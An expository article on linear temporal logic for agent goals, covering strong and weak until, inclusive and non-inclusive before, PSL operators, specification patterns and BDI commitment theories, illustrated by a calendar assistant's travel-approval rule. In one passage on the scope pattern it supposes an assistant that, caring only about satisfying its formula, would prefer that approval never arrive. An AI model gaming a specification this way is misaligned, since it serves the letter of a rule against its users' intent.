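# Linear Temporal Logic for Agent Goals: Until, Before and Violation on a Finite Prefix

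## Traces, propositions and the temporal language

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating conditions on how events unfold over time, such as that something eventually happens, that something never happens, or that one thing stays true until another becomes true. Computer scientists adopted it in the late 1970s to specify programs that run without stopping. It is now also used in hardware design, where two industry standards, PSL and SVA, build on it, as Eisner and Fisman recount in *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, and in artificial intelligence, where researchers use it to specify goals for robots and software agents. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite course of events, but anyone watching an agent at work has seen only the beginning of one.

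### Goals that a final state cannot express

The simplest kind of goal is a state of the world, and any plan that ends in that state achieves it. Many ordinary requests cannot be expressed this way. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, considers a household robot that carries a book to a sofa. If the robot must also keep out of part of the room, a goal that specifies only the end state is inadequate, because it is satisfied even if the robot drives straight through that area. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also go beyond goal states. They use LTL to express sub-goals that an agent must achieve in a particular order, a class that includes most instruction following.

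Other goals cannot be described by a final state. Pnueli (1977) pointed out in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* that halting is abnormal for an operating system, and that correct behaviour means something like granting every request for as long as the machine runs. Even programs that finish can need more than a description of their results. Two processes that run side by side may interfere with each other, so Manna and Pnueli (1981) argued in *Verification of Concurrent Programs* that nobody can work out what the pair computes from what each computes alone, without looking at the middle of the execution.

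An example adapted from *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) is a software assistant that manages a user's calendar and tasks. It must schedule a meeting, and it must not book travel until the budget is approved. The travel rule is about order. Suppose that by Friday the assistant has booked the flights and the finance office has approved the budget. The situation on Friday is the same whichever happened first, but the assistant obeyed the rule only if the approval came before the booking. The approval may also be wholly outside the assistant's control, in which case it can only wait.

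### Propositions, traces and prefixes

To state the rule formally, one first fixes a stock of atomic propositions. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each moment, with no simpler statements inside it. The assistant needs three:

- *a*: the budget is approved.
- *b*: the assistant books travel.
- *m*: the meeting is in every participant's calendar.

A labelling function takes the raw state of the world and returns the set of atomic propositions true in it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives "The robot is in the lab" and "The robot is within the wifi range" as examples of such propositions. The function discards everything else about the state, so no formula can distinguish two states with the same label. For a robot that moves continuously, the survey adds an entry to the sequence when the label changes. A "moment"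 in LTL is therefore a step in a sequence and need not correspond to a fixed length of clock time.

A trace is an infinite sequence of such moments, σ = σ(0), σ(1), σ(2), …, where each σ(i) is the set of atomic propositions true at moment i. A prefix is a finite beginning of a trace, σ(0), …, σ(n), and represents what an observer has seen so far. The names vary between fields. The robotics survey calls an infinite sequence of labels a word, and Richens and colleagues call a finite prefix of their state-and-action sequences a history.

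The logic uses infinite sequences even though every actual program eventually stops. This is partly because the programs that prompted the theory had no natural end, and partly because finite runs are easy to fit into the convention. In *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, Lamport (1980) treats a program that halts as staying in its last state forever, which makes its run infinite.

### The formulas and their meaning

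Every atomic proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are these:

- ¬φ ("not φ") and φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ")
- X φ ("next φ")
- F φ ("eventually φ")
- G φ ("always φ")
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ")

"Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way. Many authors write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.

What a formula means depends on the trace and on the moment from which one looks. Write σ, i ⊨ φ for "φ is true on trace σ at moment i". The definition goes clause by clause, from small formulas to large ones:

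- σ, i ⊨ *p*, for an atomic proposition *p*, if *p* is in σ(i).
- σ, i ⊨ ¬φ if σ, i ⊨ φ does not hold.
- σ, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if both σ, i ⊨ φ and σ, i ⊨ ψ.
- σ, i ⊨ X φ if σ, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- σ, i ⊨ F φ if σ, k ⊨ φ for some k ≥ i.
- σ, i ⊨ G φ if σ, k ⊨ φ for every k ≥ i.
- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is some k ≥ i with σ, k ⊨ ψ, and σ, j ⊨ φ for every j with i ≤ j < k.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at moment 0.

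The last clause defines the strong until, which requires ψ to hold at some point. The weak until differs only in allowing ψ never to hold, provided φ holds throughout. The condition on φ covers the moments before k, but not k itself. Since k may equal i, the present counts as part of the future, so if ψ is true now, φ U ψ is true now, whether or not φ is. Philosophers mostly use a stricter until that concerns only moments after the present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), the strict until can define "next" on a sequence of discrete steps, whereas the version above cannot, so LTL has to take X as a separate operator. The strict definition works by allowing no step between the present and the event, which must then occur at the very next step.

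F and G are only abbreviations. F φ is the same as *true* U φ, and G φ is the same as ¬F ¬φ, because φ always holds exactly when it never fails.

None of F, G and U sets a deadline. An event that happens eventually may be any finite number of steps away. Expressing a deadline requires counting steps with X, so "the budget is approved by moment 2" becomes *a* ∨ X *a* ∨ X X *a*. Dastani and colleagues left X out of their language because their goals did not require it.

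In this notation the rule about travel is (¬*b*) U *a*, and the bare request for a meeting is F *m*. The trace below has both formulas evaluated at each moment. The meeting is added to the calendars at moment 1, and at moment 2 a participant drops out and the budget is approved. The assistant books travel at moment 3, and nothing changes from moment 4 on.

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
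|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | none | *m* | *a* | *a*, *b* | *a* |
| (¬*b*) U *a* | true | true | true | true | true |
| F *m* | true | true | false | false | false |

The formula (¬*b*) U *a* is true at moment 0 if *a* holds at some moment and *b* is false at every earlier moment from 0 on. In this trace, *a* first holds at moment 2 and *b* is false at moments 0 and 1, so the trace satisfies the goal. The formula is also true at moment 3, although the assistant is booking travel then, because *a* holds at that moment and *b* has to be false only at moments before it.

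F *m* is true at moment 0 because the meeting is in the calendars at moment 1. It is false at moment 2 because the meeting is not in the calendars then or at any later moment. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at moment 0, so this trace satisfies F *m* even though the meeting was cancelled one step after it was arranged.

No user would accept that, so Dastani and colleagues wanted a richer goal for the meeting. Theirs amounts to F(*m* ∧ (*available* U *occurs*)), which says that at some moment the meeting is in the calendars, and from then on the participants stay available until it takes place. If the meeting in the table never takes place, the trace fails this goal. An assistant that never books anything still satisfies the travel rule, (¬*b*) U *a*, as soon as the approval arrives, so Dastani and colleagues expected a programmer to pair the rule with a second goal, F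 *b*.

Operators can also be nested. Dastani and colleagues consider a budget that can run out more than once. Each time it does, travel must wait for a new approval: G(*exhausted* → ((¬*b*) U *a*)). Here *a* has to mean a fresh approval. If it meant that an old approval was still on file, the until formula would be true immediately and the rule would forbid nothing. The order of nesting matters. G F *a* means that *a* is true infinitely often, because at every moment, *a* is true then or later. F G *a* means that from some moment on, *a* is always true. If the finance office approves and revokes a budget in alternate months forever, G F *a* is true but F G *a* is false.

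LTL cannot express the property that *p* holds at every even-numbered moment and may or may not hold at the odd ones. Eisner and Fisman credit this result to Pierre Wolper.

### Where the language came from

The philosopher Arthur Prior founded modern temporal logic in the 1950s with operators for "it will be the case" and "it has been the case", largely to think about determinism and free will. Hans Kamp added *since* and *until* in his 1968 doctoral dissertation, and proved that on continuous linear time the pair can express every temporal operator that first-order logic can define. Pnueli applied temporal logic to computer programs in 1977. His paper has only F and G, which cannot express the rule about travel. He mentions a similar requirement, that a system should not serve a later request before an earlier one, but sets it aside as more complicated than the two cases he treats. *On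 the temporal analysis of fairness* (1980) analysed such requirements and added *until* to the logic of programs. LTL left out *since*. As Eisner and Fisman explain, operators for the past can make formulas shorter but do not let LTL express anything new.

LTL is "linear" because it evaluates a formula on one trace at a time, and every moment in a trace has exactly one next moment. If an assistant could act in several ways, it has several possible traces, and LTL evaluates the formula on each separately. Branching-time logics combine the possible futures into a tree and can express properties of the tree, such as that approval is still possible from here. Lamport's title comes from this difference. In linear time, an event that is not "never" going to happen will happen at some time, whereas in branching time "not never" means only that it happens in at least one possible future. In a later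 note on the paper, Lamport recalled how much this confused computer scientists. "It doesn't always rain" means that the rain eventually stops, but to a programmer, "the program doesn't always produce the right answer" means that it might produce a wrong one. Lamport thought the linear reading was better for concurrent programs and the branching reading better for nondeterministic ones. The linear reading is the natural one for judging what an agent has actually done, since only one course of events takes place.

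### An infinite condition and a finite record

The clauses for F, G and U range over all the moments of an infinite trace, but an observer only ever has a finite part of one. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) treats the system's behaviour as infinite and only the observation of it as finite. For this reason it does not switch to a logic of finite sequences such as LTLf, which treats a finite sequence as a completed run. An observer's record is the beginning of a run that is still going on.

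An observer can sometimes tell whether a formula is true of a trace after seeing only a finite prefix. Once the meeting has appeared in the calendars, F *m* is true of the trace no matter what follows. Likewise, G ¬*b* is false of the trace once the assistant has booked any travel.

Suppose the observer has seen only the first two moments of the table, with nothing true at moment 0 and only *m* true at moment 1, and wants to know whether the trace satisfies (¬*b*) U *a*. If the budget is approved at moment 2, the trace satisfies the goal. If the assistant books travel at moment 2 without approval, the trace violates the goal, and nothing later can change that. LTL formulas don't refer to alternative futures, but what a prefix settles depends on all the ways the trace could continue. In one continuation, the approval never comes and the assistant never books. That trace also violates the goal,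 since a strong until requires the approval to happen, but an observer could not detect the violation at any moment because the approval could still come at the next one.

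## What "until" and "before" mean, and their strong and weak forms

An assistant is told, "Don't book travel until the budget is approved." If approval never comes and the assistant never books, it violates (¬*b*) U *a*, though few people who give that instruction would blame it. The instruction leaves open whether approval has to come and whether the assistant may book at the very moment of approval. LTL has a different formula for each combination of answers.

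### Must the awaited event happen?

The strong until, *p* U *q*, requires *q* to happen, and the weak until, written *p* W *q*, does not. Two identities connect them:

- *p* W *q* = (*p* U *q*) ∨ G *p*
- *p* U *q* = (*p* W *q*) ∧ F *q*

Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking Lecture #7*, explains the difference between strong and weak until through a law that both obey. The formula "*p* until *q*" is true now exactly if *q* is true now, or *p* is true now and the formula is true at the next moment. On most traces this law determines whether the formula is true, because after finitely many steps either *q* happens or *p* fails. If *p* holds forever and *q* never happens, however, the law requires only that the formula have the same truth value at every moment, so it could be always true or always false. Strong until is the smallest solution of the law, which excludes such traces, and weak until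 is the largest, which includes them.

For the travel rule, the second identity separates a demand on the assistant from a demand on the finance office. The assistant can always satisfy (¬*b*) W *a* by not booking, but it may have no way to bring about F *a*. The goal (¬*b*) U *a* requires both, so the assistant fails whenever the finance office does nothing. A user who wants the assistant to chase the approval can state F *a* as a separate goal and then see which of the two failed.

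Neither strong nor weak until restricts *p* once *q* has happened. In English, "the shop is open until six" suggests that it closes at six, but in LTL the shop could stay open all night. To require the closing, we have to write it into the formula, for instance as *open* U (*six* ∧ ¬*open*).

### From "until" to "before"

"The approval comes before any travel" states the same rule using "before". A booking (*b*) with no earlier approval (*a*) breaks the rule, and the strong until (¬*a*) U *b* describes that violation. The rule is therefore the negation, ¬((¬*a*) U *b*). This is the weak before, which allows *b* only if *a* has happened earlier but doesn't require *a* to happen at all.

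A formula that begins with a negation is awkward to read, but the negation of a strong until is always a weak until. Katoen gives the identity:

¬(*p* U *q*) = (*p* ∧ ¬*q*) W (¬*p* ∧ ¬*q*)

The right-hand side lists the two ways in which an until can fail. Either *q* never happens while *p* goes on forever, or *p* gives out at a moment when *q* has still not happened. Putting ¬*a* for *p* and *b* for *q* gives (¬*a* ∧ ¬*b*) W (*a* ∧ ¬*b*). The ¬*a* on the left is redundant. The left side has to hold only up to the first moment with approval and no booking, and any earlier moment without a booking must also be one without approval. So the weak before is

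(¬*b*) W (*a* ∧ ¬*b*).

The strong form of "before" replaces W with U, giving (¬*b*) U (*a* ∧ ¬*b*). It requires the approval to happen, and to happen before any booking.

Logicians also write the weak before with an operator called release, defined by φ R ψ = ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). The formula φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the first moment when φ holds, or forever if φ never holds. The weak before is *a* R ¬*b*, which forbids booking up to and including the moment of approval. The weak until (¬*b*) W *a*, by contrast, allows booking at that moment. Each operator can still be defined using the other, and Katoen gives the translation φ W ψ = (¬φ ∨ ψ) R (φ ∨ ψ).

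Release is useful mainly for rewriting. Because ¬(φ U ψ) is equivalent to (¬φ) R (¬ψ), it lets us push every negation in a formula inward to the atomic propositions. The resulting formula is at most a constant factor longer than the original.

### When both events fall on the same moment

The strong before, (¬*b*) U (*a* ∧ ¬*b*), differs slightly from (¬*b*) U *a*, the formula given earlier for the travel rule. If the approval and the first booking happen at the same moment, the shorter formula is true, because *b* has to be false only at moments before the approval. The longer formula is false, because it requires a moment at which the budget is approved and no booking takes place. A "before" that lets the two events coincide is called inclusive. The inclusive weak before is (¬*b*) W *a*, and the inclusive strong before is (¬*b*) U *a*.

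Hardware designers need all of these variants, since a request and its acknowledgement can arrive in the same clock cycle. PSL, defined in Accellera's *Property Specification Language Reference Manual* (2004), has an operator for each variant, four called "until" and four called "before". An exclamation mark in the name means that the operator is strong, and an underscore means that it is inclusive. The manual describes each operator in English, and Eisner and Fisman (2008), in *Proposed New Appendix B for IEEE 1850 (PSL)*, give formulas that agree with the ones above.

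Two of PSL's naming conventions can confuse a reader who comes from LTL. Plain `until` is weak in PSL but strong in most writing on LTL, so LTL's U is written `until!` in PSL. The underscore, which marks the inclusive form, makes "until" stricter but "before" more lenient. An inclusive until requires its left side to still hold at the moment the right side becomes true, while an inclusive before allows both sides to become true at the same moment. As a result, every "before" formula can be rewritten as an "until" formula with the underscore switched.

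The table gives the value of each of the four forms at moment 0 on five traces. Here *a* and *b* are events, each true at no more than one moment, and neither is true at moment 0.

| Formula | PSL name | The same with "until" | *a*, then *b* | *a* and *b* together | *b*, then *a* | *b* only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¬*b*) U (*a* ∧ ¬*b*) | `a before! b` | `(not b) until!_ a` | true | false | false | false | false |
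| (¬*b*) W (*a* ∧ ¬*b*) | `a before b` | `(not b) until_ a` | true | false | false | false | true |
| (¬*b*) U *a* | `a before!_ b` | `(not b) until! a` | true | true | false | false | false |
| (¬*b*) W *a* | `a before_ b` | `(not b) until a` | true | true | false | false | true |

All four reject a booking made before its approval or without one. They differ only in whether they allow the booking and approval to happen at the same step, and whether they allow a run in which neither happens. The top row is the most demanding, so any trace that satisfies it also satisfies the other three, and the bottom row is the least demanding.

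All four formulas are true on a sixth kind of trace, where the approval arrives and the assistant never books. Accellera's English definitions cover this case explicitly for the strong operators, by stating that the right-hand event may never hold, but not for the weak ones, so it is safer to rely on the formulas here.

Whether a user should choose an inclusive form depends on how long a moment lasts. Suppose the assistant's log has one entry per day. If the approval arrives at ten and the assistant books at three, the entry for that day contains both *a* and *b*. The entry is the same if the assistant books at nine and the approval arrives at four. An inclusive rule accepts both days and a non-inclusive rule rejects both, although the assistant waited for approval only on the first. The labelling function doesn't record the order of events within a day, so neither formula can distinguish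 the two cases, and the user needs a log with shorter steps.

Lecture slides on PSL from Chalmers University of Technology give the example of a device that may not make a second request until it has received an acknowledgement of the first. An acknowledgement could coincide with the request it answers or with the next request. To allow only the former, the slides use `always (req -> (ack or next (ack before req)))`. The `next` is needed because `before` counts the present moment, so without it the request just made would itself be the one that `before` forbids.

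The travel rule needs a similar change if every trip requires its own approval. All four formulas in the table stop restricting the assistant after the first approval, so one approval permits any number of trips. The additional formula G(*b* → X((¬*b*) W (*a* ∧ ¬*b*))) requires a new approval between each booking and the next, as long as *a* is true only at steps where an approval arrives.

### Looking back from the booking

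A person checking expense claims would probably apply the rule backwards: for each booking, look for an earlier approval. Some versions of LTL have operators for this. One of them appears in *Tempus fugit* (2026), a game that teaches temporal logic, in which the trace grows as the player moves through a level. Write O *p* ("once *p*") for "*p* is true now or was true at some earlier moment". The rule becomes

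G(*b* → O *a*),

which is equivalent to the inclusive weak before, (¬*b*) W *a*. If no booking ever happens, both are true. Otherwise both require an approval no later than the first booking, and an approval that precedes the first booking precedes all the others too. For the non-inclusive form, the approval must lie strictly in the past: G(*b* → Y O *a*), where Y φ means that there was a previous moment and φ was true at it.

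The backward form is always weak because it requires nothing until a booking takes place. The strong form requires adding F *a*.

It also shows that the approval need only have happened once. If the finance office approves the budget on Monday and revokes the approval on Tuesday, an assistant that books on Wednesday satisfies every formula given so far. Requiring the approval to still be in force takes a different, simpler formula, G(*b* → *a*), where *a* is true for as long as the approval stands.

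The forward and backward forms are equivalent only when evaluated at moment 0. Inside a larger formula they can differ, because O can be satisfied by something that happened before its part of the formula starts to apply. For example, a rule might require travel to wait for an approval each time the budget runs out. In G(*exhausted* → ((¬*b*) W *a*)), the approval has to come when the budget runs out or later. If G(*b* → O *a*) replaces the weak until, an approval from last year is enough.

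Past operators can also make properties much easier to write. Eisner and Fisman give the example of a signal that should appear if and only if a data transfer has just finished. Forward-looking operators can easily express that the signal follows every transfer, but Eisner and Fisman say it is extremely difficult to use them to express the converse, that the signal appears only when a transfer has just finished. PSL therefore has an operator, `ended`, that is true at the moment when a given sequence of events completes.

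Designers of rules for AI agents also use the backward form. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that constrains a language model's tool calls, which are its requests to run outside programs. A rule in Agent-C can use the predicate Before to require, for example, that the agent called an authentication tool before making a restricted call. The predicate is non-inclusive, since a rule about a call at time *t* can refer only to outputs from times before *t*. It is also weak, because the rule requires nothing if the agent never makes the restricted call. A separate predicate, Seq, requires a sequence of calls to happen, which is more than a strong before requires, since a strong before requires only the earlier of the two events.

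### "S precedes P" and "no P before R"

Few engineers derive such formulas from scratch, and Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) argued in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* that they should not have to. One of their examples requires that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. Writing this in LTL takes five untils nested inside one another. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, tool builders and student projects, and found that 92% were instances of a small set of patterns. Each pattern comes with ready-made formulas, and the engineer fills in the propositions.

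The travel rule is an instance of the precedence pattern, "*S* precedes *P*". The Specification Patterns project's web page, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, gives it as (¬*P*) W *S*, the inclusive weak before. The 1999 paper gives it as F *P* → ((¬*P*) U (*S* ∧ ¬*P*)). By the web page's identity *p* W *q* = F ¬*p* → (*p* U *q*), this is also a weak before, but a non-inclusive one, and the paper notes that *S* must strictly precede *P*. Engineers therefore get different rules for coinciding events depending on which formula they copy. The treatment also varies within the paper, whose formula for precedence in the part of a run before some event *R*, F *R* → ((¬*P*) U (*S* ∨ *R*)), accepts a trace on which *S* and *P* first happen together.

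That last formula combines a pattern with a scope, the stretch of the run over which the pattern has to hold. Dwyer and colleagues distinguish five scopes: the whole run, the part before an event, the part after an event, the part between two events, and a variant of "between" that continues if the closing event never comes. The word "before" thus enters a second time, with another meaning. The pattern for the absence of *P* before *R* is

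F *R* → ((¬*P*) U *R*).

The formula includes the condition F *R* because Dwyer and colleagues treat scopes as optional. If *R* never happens, the run has no part "before *R*", so the property is true whatever else occurs.

"No travel before the approval" sounds like an instance of this pattern, and with *b* and *a* filled in it becomes F *a* → ((¬*b*) U *a*). This scope formula agrees with the precedence formula, (¬*b*) W *a*, on four of the five traces in the table. They differ on the trace where the assistant books and the approval never comes, which violates the precedence formula but satisfies the scope formula. Under the scope formula, an assistant whose budget is never approved may therefore book any amount of travel. An unapproved booking becomes a violation only if the approval later arrives, so an assistant that had already booked, and cared only about satisfying the formula, would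 do best if the approval never came.

By the same identity, the precedence formula (¬*b*) W *a* can also be written F *b* → ((¬*b*) U *a*), which differs from the scope formula only in the letter after F. At least one tool has confused the two. The bug report *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns* (2019) describes the error in AutoFOCUS3, a design tool for embedded software from the German research institute fortiss. For "*P* is absent before *R*", the tool generated F *P* → ((¬*P*) U *R*) instead of F *R* → ((¬*P*) U *R*). The faulty formula is equivalent to (¬*P*) W *R*, so anyone who selected the scope got the precedence pattern "*R* precedes *P*" without being told.

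This error made the property stricter. Every trace that satisfies the faulty formula also satisfies the intended one, so a designer would have seen false alarms but missed no violations. For the travel rule, the faulty formula is the better choice. The same substitution has worse consequences in the tool's pattern for "*P* holds throughout the time before *R*". There the tool produced F *P* → (*P* U *R*), which is true if *P* never holds. A check that a safety guard stays closed before a machine starts would then pass on a run in which the machine started and the guard was never closed. The fortiss developers closed the report in February 2019.

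### How people and language models misread them

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies misunderstandings of LTL. The work began after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed. Over two years, Greenman and colleagues surveyed students in three successive runs of a university logic course and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, most of whom worked on formal methods.

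Two of the recurring errors concern the choices in the table. Some respondents read U as W, forgetting that the awaited event has to happen. Others took *p* U *q* to rule out moments when both *p* and *q* are true. Experienced users made these errors too. Translating from English into LTL caused more mistakes than translating back or judging whether a given trace satisfies a formula. People translate in that direction when they write goals. Greenman and colleagues point out that a verification or planning tool has no safeguard against a formula its user has misunderstood.

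Language models now do some of this translation, and they can mistranslate the word "unless". *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which draws on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o translated a rule for combining the readings of two navigation units that was to apply unless a certain condition occurred. GPT-4o turned "unless" into a plain negation and left out the until, so its formula did not limit the rule to the time before the condition occurs.

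The paper lists U as the missing operator. But U requires the condition to occur eventually, so if it might never occur, even the corrected formula is too strong and W is the better translation. Katoen gives "unless" as another name for the weak until, but the word can also be read differently. Accellera's manual translates "a request is always followed by an acknowledge, unless a cancellation occurs" with the `abort` operator, which cancels any obligations still open when the cancellation arrives.

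In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), several language models translated requirements after seeing only a few worked examples. They generally succeeded more often when a requirement had a clear condition and response, or an action that continues until something ends it. One requirement was that a system must keep retrying a failed set-up until one of several stopping conditions occurs. Every model translated it perfectly, although it involved many propositions and was rated "hard". The until operator itself seems to cause less difficulty than English sentences that imply it without stating it.

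## How agents are given temporal formulas as goals

When a user says "arrange the meeting, and don't give up until it's done", the outcome they want is F *m*, and "until" specifies how long the assistant must keep F *m* as a goal. Designers of software agents use temporal operators both to describe outcomes and to specify how long an agent must pursue them. Achieving the outcome doesn't imply that the agent pursued it for long enough, or the reverse. Someone else may arrange the meeting after the assistant drops the goal, or the assistant may keep the goal forever without arranging the meeting.

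### How long an agent keeps a goal

The standard account of keeping a goal comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*. They describe how committed an agent is by stating when it may drop a goal. Their central concept is the persistent goal. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent *x* has φ as a persistent goal when three clauses are true:

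- CHOOSE *x* (LATER φ)
- BEL *x* ¬φ
- BEFORE (BEL *x* φ ∨ BEL *x* G ¬φ) (¬CHOOSE *x* (LATER φ))

BEL *x* ψ means that ψ is true in every course of events that *x* considers possible. The agent selects which of these courses to aim for, and CHOOSE *x* ψ means that ψ is true in every course it selects. LATER φ means that φ is false now and will be true at some later moment.

Under the first clause, the agent aims for φ, and under the second, it believes that φ is not yet true. The third clause is the commitment. Before the agent stops aiming for φ, it must come to believe either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

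BEFORE is weak, so the third clause does not require the agent ever to stop. If a participant never answers the invitation and the assistant never comes to believe that the meeting is either arranged or impossible, the assistant has to keep trying forever.

BEFORE also has to be inclusive. The agent aims only for courses of events that it considers possible, so once it believes that the meeting is in the calendars, it can't still be aiming to put it there later. The goal therefore ends at the moment the belief begins. A non-inclusive BEFORE would require the agent to hold the belief at an earlier moment, while it still had the goal, so no agent could ever drop a persistent goal. Both versions appear in the course slides of Herzig and Lorini (2009), *Individual and Collective Intentionality*. Their definition of *p* Before *q* lets *p* and *q* become true at the same moment, but the formula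 they give as its equivalent, ¬(¬*p* Until *q*), is the non-inclusive form if "until" has its usual meaning.

Since BEFORE is weak, commitment alone doesn't guarantee success. Cohen and Levesque add the assumption that no agent persists forever, so the agent drops the goal at some moment. By the third clause, it then believes that φ is achieved or that φ is impossible. If it never comes to believe φ impossible, and it is "competent" about φ, meaning that it believes φ only when φ is true, then φ has come true.

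Munindar Singh objected in 1992 that this argument never mentions what the agent does. On that argument, an agent could bring about an improbable event by committing to it and sitting still. Creel and colleagues respond by adding an assumption they call "no infinite deferral". An agent that drops a persistent goal for any reason other than impossibility must at some moment have believed that an action it was about to perform would bring φ about. If that belief was correct, φ came true because of the action. This removes the absurd case, but only by postulating that agents don't procrastinate. As Creel (2005) notes in an earlier thesis with the same title, Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for designers, so the designer has to make the postulate true.

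Singh also found a problem caused by the second clause. Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as a persistent goal of having just done it. An agent that has just rung an alarm believes that it has just rung it, so it can't intend to ring it again. Creel and colleagues solve this by attaching an outcome to each intention. For example, a lumberjack can intend to swing the axe again because each swing is meant to make a deeper cut than the last.

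The two permitted reasons for dropping a goal don't cover many cases in which an agent should drop one. If the project that the meeting was about is finished, the assistant should stop trying to arrange the meeting, even though the meeting is neither arranged nor impossible. Herzig and Lorini therefore show a second definition, which adds a condition *q* as a third reason. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call commitment without such a condition "fanatical" and commitment with it "relativized". The definition lets the designer choose *q*, and if *q* is nearly always true, the agent is hardly committed because it can drop the goal at almost any time.

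Rao and Georgeff's own theory treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire (hence "BDI"). They express commitment with "until" instead of "before": the agent keeps an intention until it has certain beliefs. They state explicitly that this until is weak, so they too allow an agent to keep an intention forever.

A programming language can enforce part of this without any temporal formula. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) introduced the language GOAL, which gives each agent a list of beliefs and a list of goals, and doesn't allow a goal that follows from the beliefs. When the assistant adds *m* to its beliefs, *m* disappears from its goals. These goals contain no temporal operators, but each behaves as if it had an F in front. An agent may have both "at home" and "at the movies" as goals without having the impossible goal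 of being in both places at once, just as F *p* ∧ F *q* does not imply F(*p* ∧ *q*).

### Goal types built from "achieve" and "maintain"

GOAL has no way to state the travel rule as a goal, because the rule is about order. Dastani and colleagues put the temporal formula into the goal itself, but they accept only a few patterns of formula. Each pattern is translated by rules into two basic goals that existing agent languages can already handle:

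- A(φ): achieve φ. The agent drops this goal when it believes φ.
- M(φ, τ): keep φ true until τ. The agent drops this goal when it believes τ.

Here φ and τ contain no temporal operators. M(φ, ⊥), where ⊥ is a statement that is never true, means keeping φ true forever.

The agent has one list for the temporal goals its programmer gave it and another for the basic goals it is working on. A new temporal goal starts suspended, and a new basic goal starts active. Rules then compare the agent's beliefs with a starting condition and activate, suspend or drop the temporal goal. Suspending or dropping it can add a basic goal at the same time, so an agent usually drops a temporal goal because a basic goal has replaced it.

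| Goal type | Formula | Starting condition | If the agent believes it | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve | F φ | φ | drop the goal | drop the goal, add A(φ) |
| Maintain | G φ | φ | drop the goal, add M(φ, ⊥) | suspend the goal, add A(φ) |
| Maintain until | φ U τ | φ | drop the goal, add M(φ, τ) | suspend the goal, add A(φ) |
| Achieve, then maintain | F(τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) | τ ∧ φ | drop the goal, add M(φ, τ′) | suspend the goal, add A(τ ∧ φ) |
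| Achieve, then maintain forever | F(τ ∧ G φ) | τ ∧ φ | drop the goal, add M(φ, ⊥) | suspend the goal, add A(τ ∧ φ) |
| Triggered maintenance | G(τ → (φ U τ′)) | τ ∧ φ | suspend the goal, add M(φ, τ′) | leave it suspended |

In all rows but the first, a suspended goal becomes active once the agent believes the starting condition holds. For an achieve goal, the programmer must supply the activation rule, which can be as simple as "always activate".

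The goal for the meeting, F(*m* ∧ (*available* U *occurs*)), is an "achieve, then maintain" goal. When the assistant receives it, the meeting is not yet in the calendars, so the assistant suspends the goal and adds A(*m* ∧ *available*). It then looks for a time that suits everyone. Once it believes that the meeting is in the calendars and the participants are available, it drops the achieve goal, reactivates the temporal goal and replaces it with M(*available*, *occurs*). It keeps this goal until the meeting takes place. The assistant has to achieve *m* and *available* together because it can maintain availability only from a moment when the participants are available.

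The travel rule, (¬*b*) U *a*, is simpler. If the assistant isn't booking anything when it receives the rule, it adds M(¬*b*, *a*) and waits.

Triggered maintenance, written G(*exhausted* → ((¬*b*) U *a*)), covers the budget that can run out repeatedly. When the budget runs out, the assistant adds M(¬*b*, *a*) and suspends the temporal goal rather than dropping it, so the rule can apply again next year. Without a further restriction, the assistant would keep activating and suspending the goal for as long as the budget stayed empty. Dastani and colleagues prevent this loop by barring reactivation until the agent has carried out the plan it made for the goal.

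In the earlier framework on which Dastani and colleagues built, the agent dropped an achieve goal when it believed the goal had succeeded or become impossible, as with a persistent goal. The 2011 rules keep only the first condition. They include no rule for giving up on A(φ), because Dastani and colleagues assume that every achieve goal eventually succeeds. That assumption is false for a meeting between people with incompatible calendars, and the assistant would search forever. A later framework, *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, lets an agent abort or suspend goals of all the common types.

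### Does the awaited event have to come?

Dastani and colleagues prove that their rules are correct: when a temporal goal is active, the agent's run satisfies the formula from that moment on. For "maintain until", the proposition is that if φ U τ is active at moment *i* and the agent believes φ then, φ U τ is true at *i*. The proof has two steps:

1. By the rules, M(φ, τ) is among the basic goals at moment *i* + 1.
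2. By assumption, whenever M(φ, τ) is active, there is a present or later moment *j* at which the agent believes τ, and it believes φ at every moment until then.

Since the agent also believes φ at moment *i*, this is the definition of the strong until.

Only the assumption guarantees that the awaited event τ occurs, since no rule has the agent do anything to bring it about. Suppose the finance office never approves the budget and the assistant never books. The assistant has followed every rule, M(¬*b*, *a*) stays active forever, and (¬*b*) U *a* is false. The run breaks the assumption, so it doesn't contradict the proposition. But in Dastani and colleagues' example, the approval may be outside the assistant's control.

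They defend the assumption as realistic by pointing to techniques that let an agent look ahead and avoid courses of action that would violate a maintain goal. Looking ahead can stop the assistant from booking but can't make the finance office approve anything, so the defence supports only the half of the assumption about φ.

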